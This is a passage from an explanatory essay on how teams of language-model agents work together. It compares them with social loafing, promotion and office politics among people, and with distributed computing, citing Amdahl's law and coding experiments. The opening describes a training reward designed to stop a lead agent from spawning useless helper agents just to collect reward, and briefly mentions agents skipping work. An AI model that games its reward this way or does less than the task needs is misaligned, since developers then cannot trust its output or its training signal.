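The first term rewards the result of the task, the second rewards real gains in speed, and the third rewards helpers for finishing their work. During training, λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero. This encourages the lead agent to use helpers early on, but by the end only the result is rewarded, so starting useless helpers no longer earns any reward. The developer hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce this.

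All these cases come from training. An agent with frozen weights gains nothing by doing less, so if it skips work, the cause lies in its earlier training or in its context. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) examines the context. It starts from social loafing, people's tendency to try less hard in larger groups, and models how an agent's independent reasoning declines under peer pressure. But the experiment doesn't include real exchanges between agents, and going along with a group isn't quite the same as saving effort.

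Firms use promotion both to motivate people and to select who does which job. Findings about motivation wouldn't apply to an agent that gains nothing from a higher post, but findings about selection could. According to the Peter principle, firms promote people for being good at their current job until they reach a job they are bad at. This doesn't depend on ambition, so a harness that made the best coder the lead agent could also end up with a bad lead.

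Office politics requires members with different aims and something to compete for. Fresh copies of one model should have the same aims, but copies that spend months training on different rewards may not. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that developers train agents as if other agents were a fixed part of the environment, which can fail when what is good for one agent is bad for the group. A sales agent and a delivery agent that share a computing budget could face such a conflict. None of this evidence shows agents forming alliances or trading favors, so findings about politics have the least support for applying to AI systems.

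### Is distributed computing a better guide?

In March 2026, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues proposed in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* basing the design of agent teams on distributed computing, the study of many machines working together, rather than on how people work together.

They list four properties that agent teams share with such systems. Each member works from its own limited view of the whole (independence), members exchange messages (communication), several work at the same time (concurrency), and any of them can stall or make errors (fallibility). None of these properties requires members to have motives, so designers don't have to ask how closely an agent resembles an employee.

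The approach also makes predictions. Amdahl's law limits how much faster s workers can finish a job if only a fraction p of it can run in parallel:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Five workers can finish a job at most 3.6 times as fast as one worker if 90 percent of the work can be done in parallel, and at most 1.2 times as fast if only 20 percent can.

Mieczkowski and colleagues had teams of one to five copies of a model work on sets of 20 coding subtasks, which depended on each other to varying degrees. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks. As the law predicts, teams gained most on the most parallel jobs and almost nothing on the most sequential ones, where they used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent. In the second experiment, agents chose their own subtasks. The table shows the median results.

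| | Researchers assigned subtasks | Agents chose subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Average wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organized team was therefore slower than one agent working alone. Its members overwrote each other's files and started subtasks before the earlier ones were ready, but it lost less time to slow members because others could take over their work. Engineers know these problems well from networks of machines, and AI teams already use some of their remedies, such as the lock that stops two Claude Code workers from claiming the same task.

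Mieczkowski and colleagues treat the first arrangement as centralized, but they, rather than a lead agent, divided up the work in advance, knowing which subtasks depended on which. A lead agent would have to work out those dependencies and might get them wrong, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of having one.

Language models also break some of the theory's assumptions. In the classical theory, a group with B faulty agents can still reach agreement if it has at least 3B + 1 agents in total, so a group of seven can tolerate two faulty ones. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that prompted language models can fail to agree even under these conditions. Filters from the classical theory, which make each agent ignore the most extreme values it receives, restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other.

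Not everything that can go wrong has such a remedy. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a method that can guarantee that agents never get stuck waiting for each other's messages, but not that their answers are right. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the meaning of messages can drift over several rounds without an obvious error at any step, a problem the classical theory of coordination doesn't cover.

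The gap is larger when members learn. Distributed computing usually treats each machine as running a fixed program, so an operator can replace a failed machine with another that does the same thing. This describes fresh sessions of one model well, and every team in the two experiments consisted of copies working on a single project. It is less accurate for the hundred payment agents once they have learned separately for a few months. Software could detect that two of them had changed the same refund rule, but it couldn't decide which shop's experience should count for more.

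Amdahl's law also can't explain why a team would set up its fiftieth shop faster than its first, because it treats each worker's speed as fixed. The learning curve can, if the agents keep and use what they learned from earlier shops. Mieczkowski and colleagues leave mixed teams to future research and suggest adapting methods that distribute work among unequal machines. Such methods could send each job to the agent best suited to it, but they would need a record of what each agent is good at, and that record would need continual updating if the agents learn every day.
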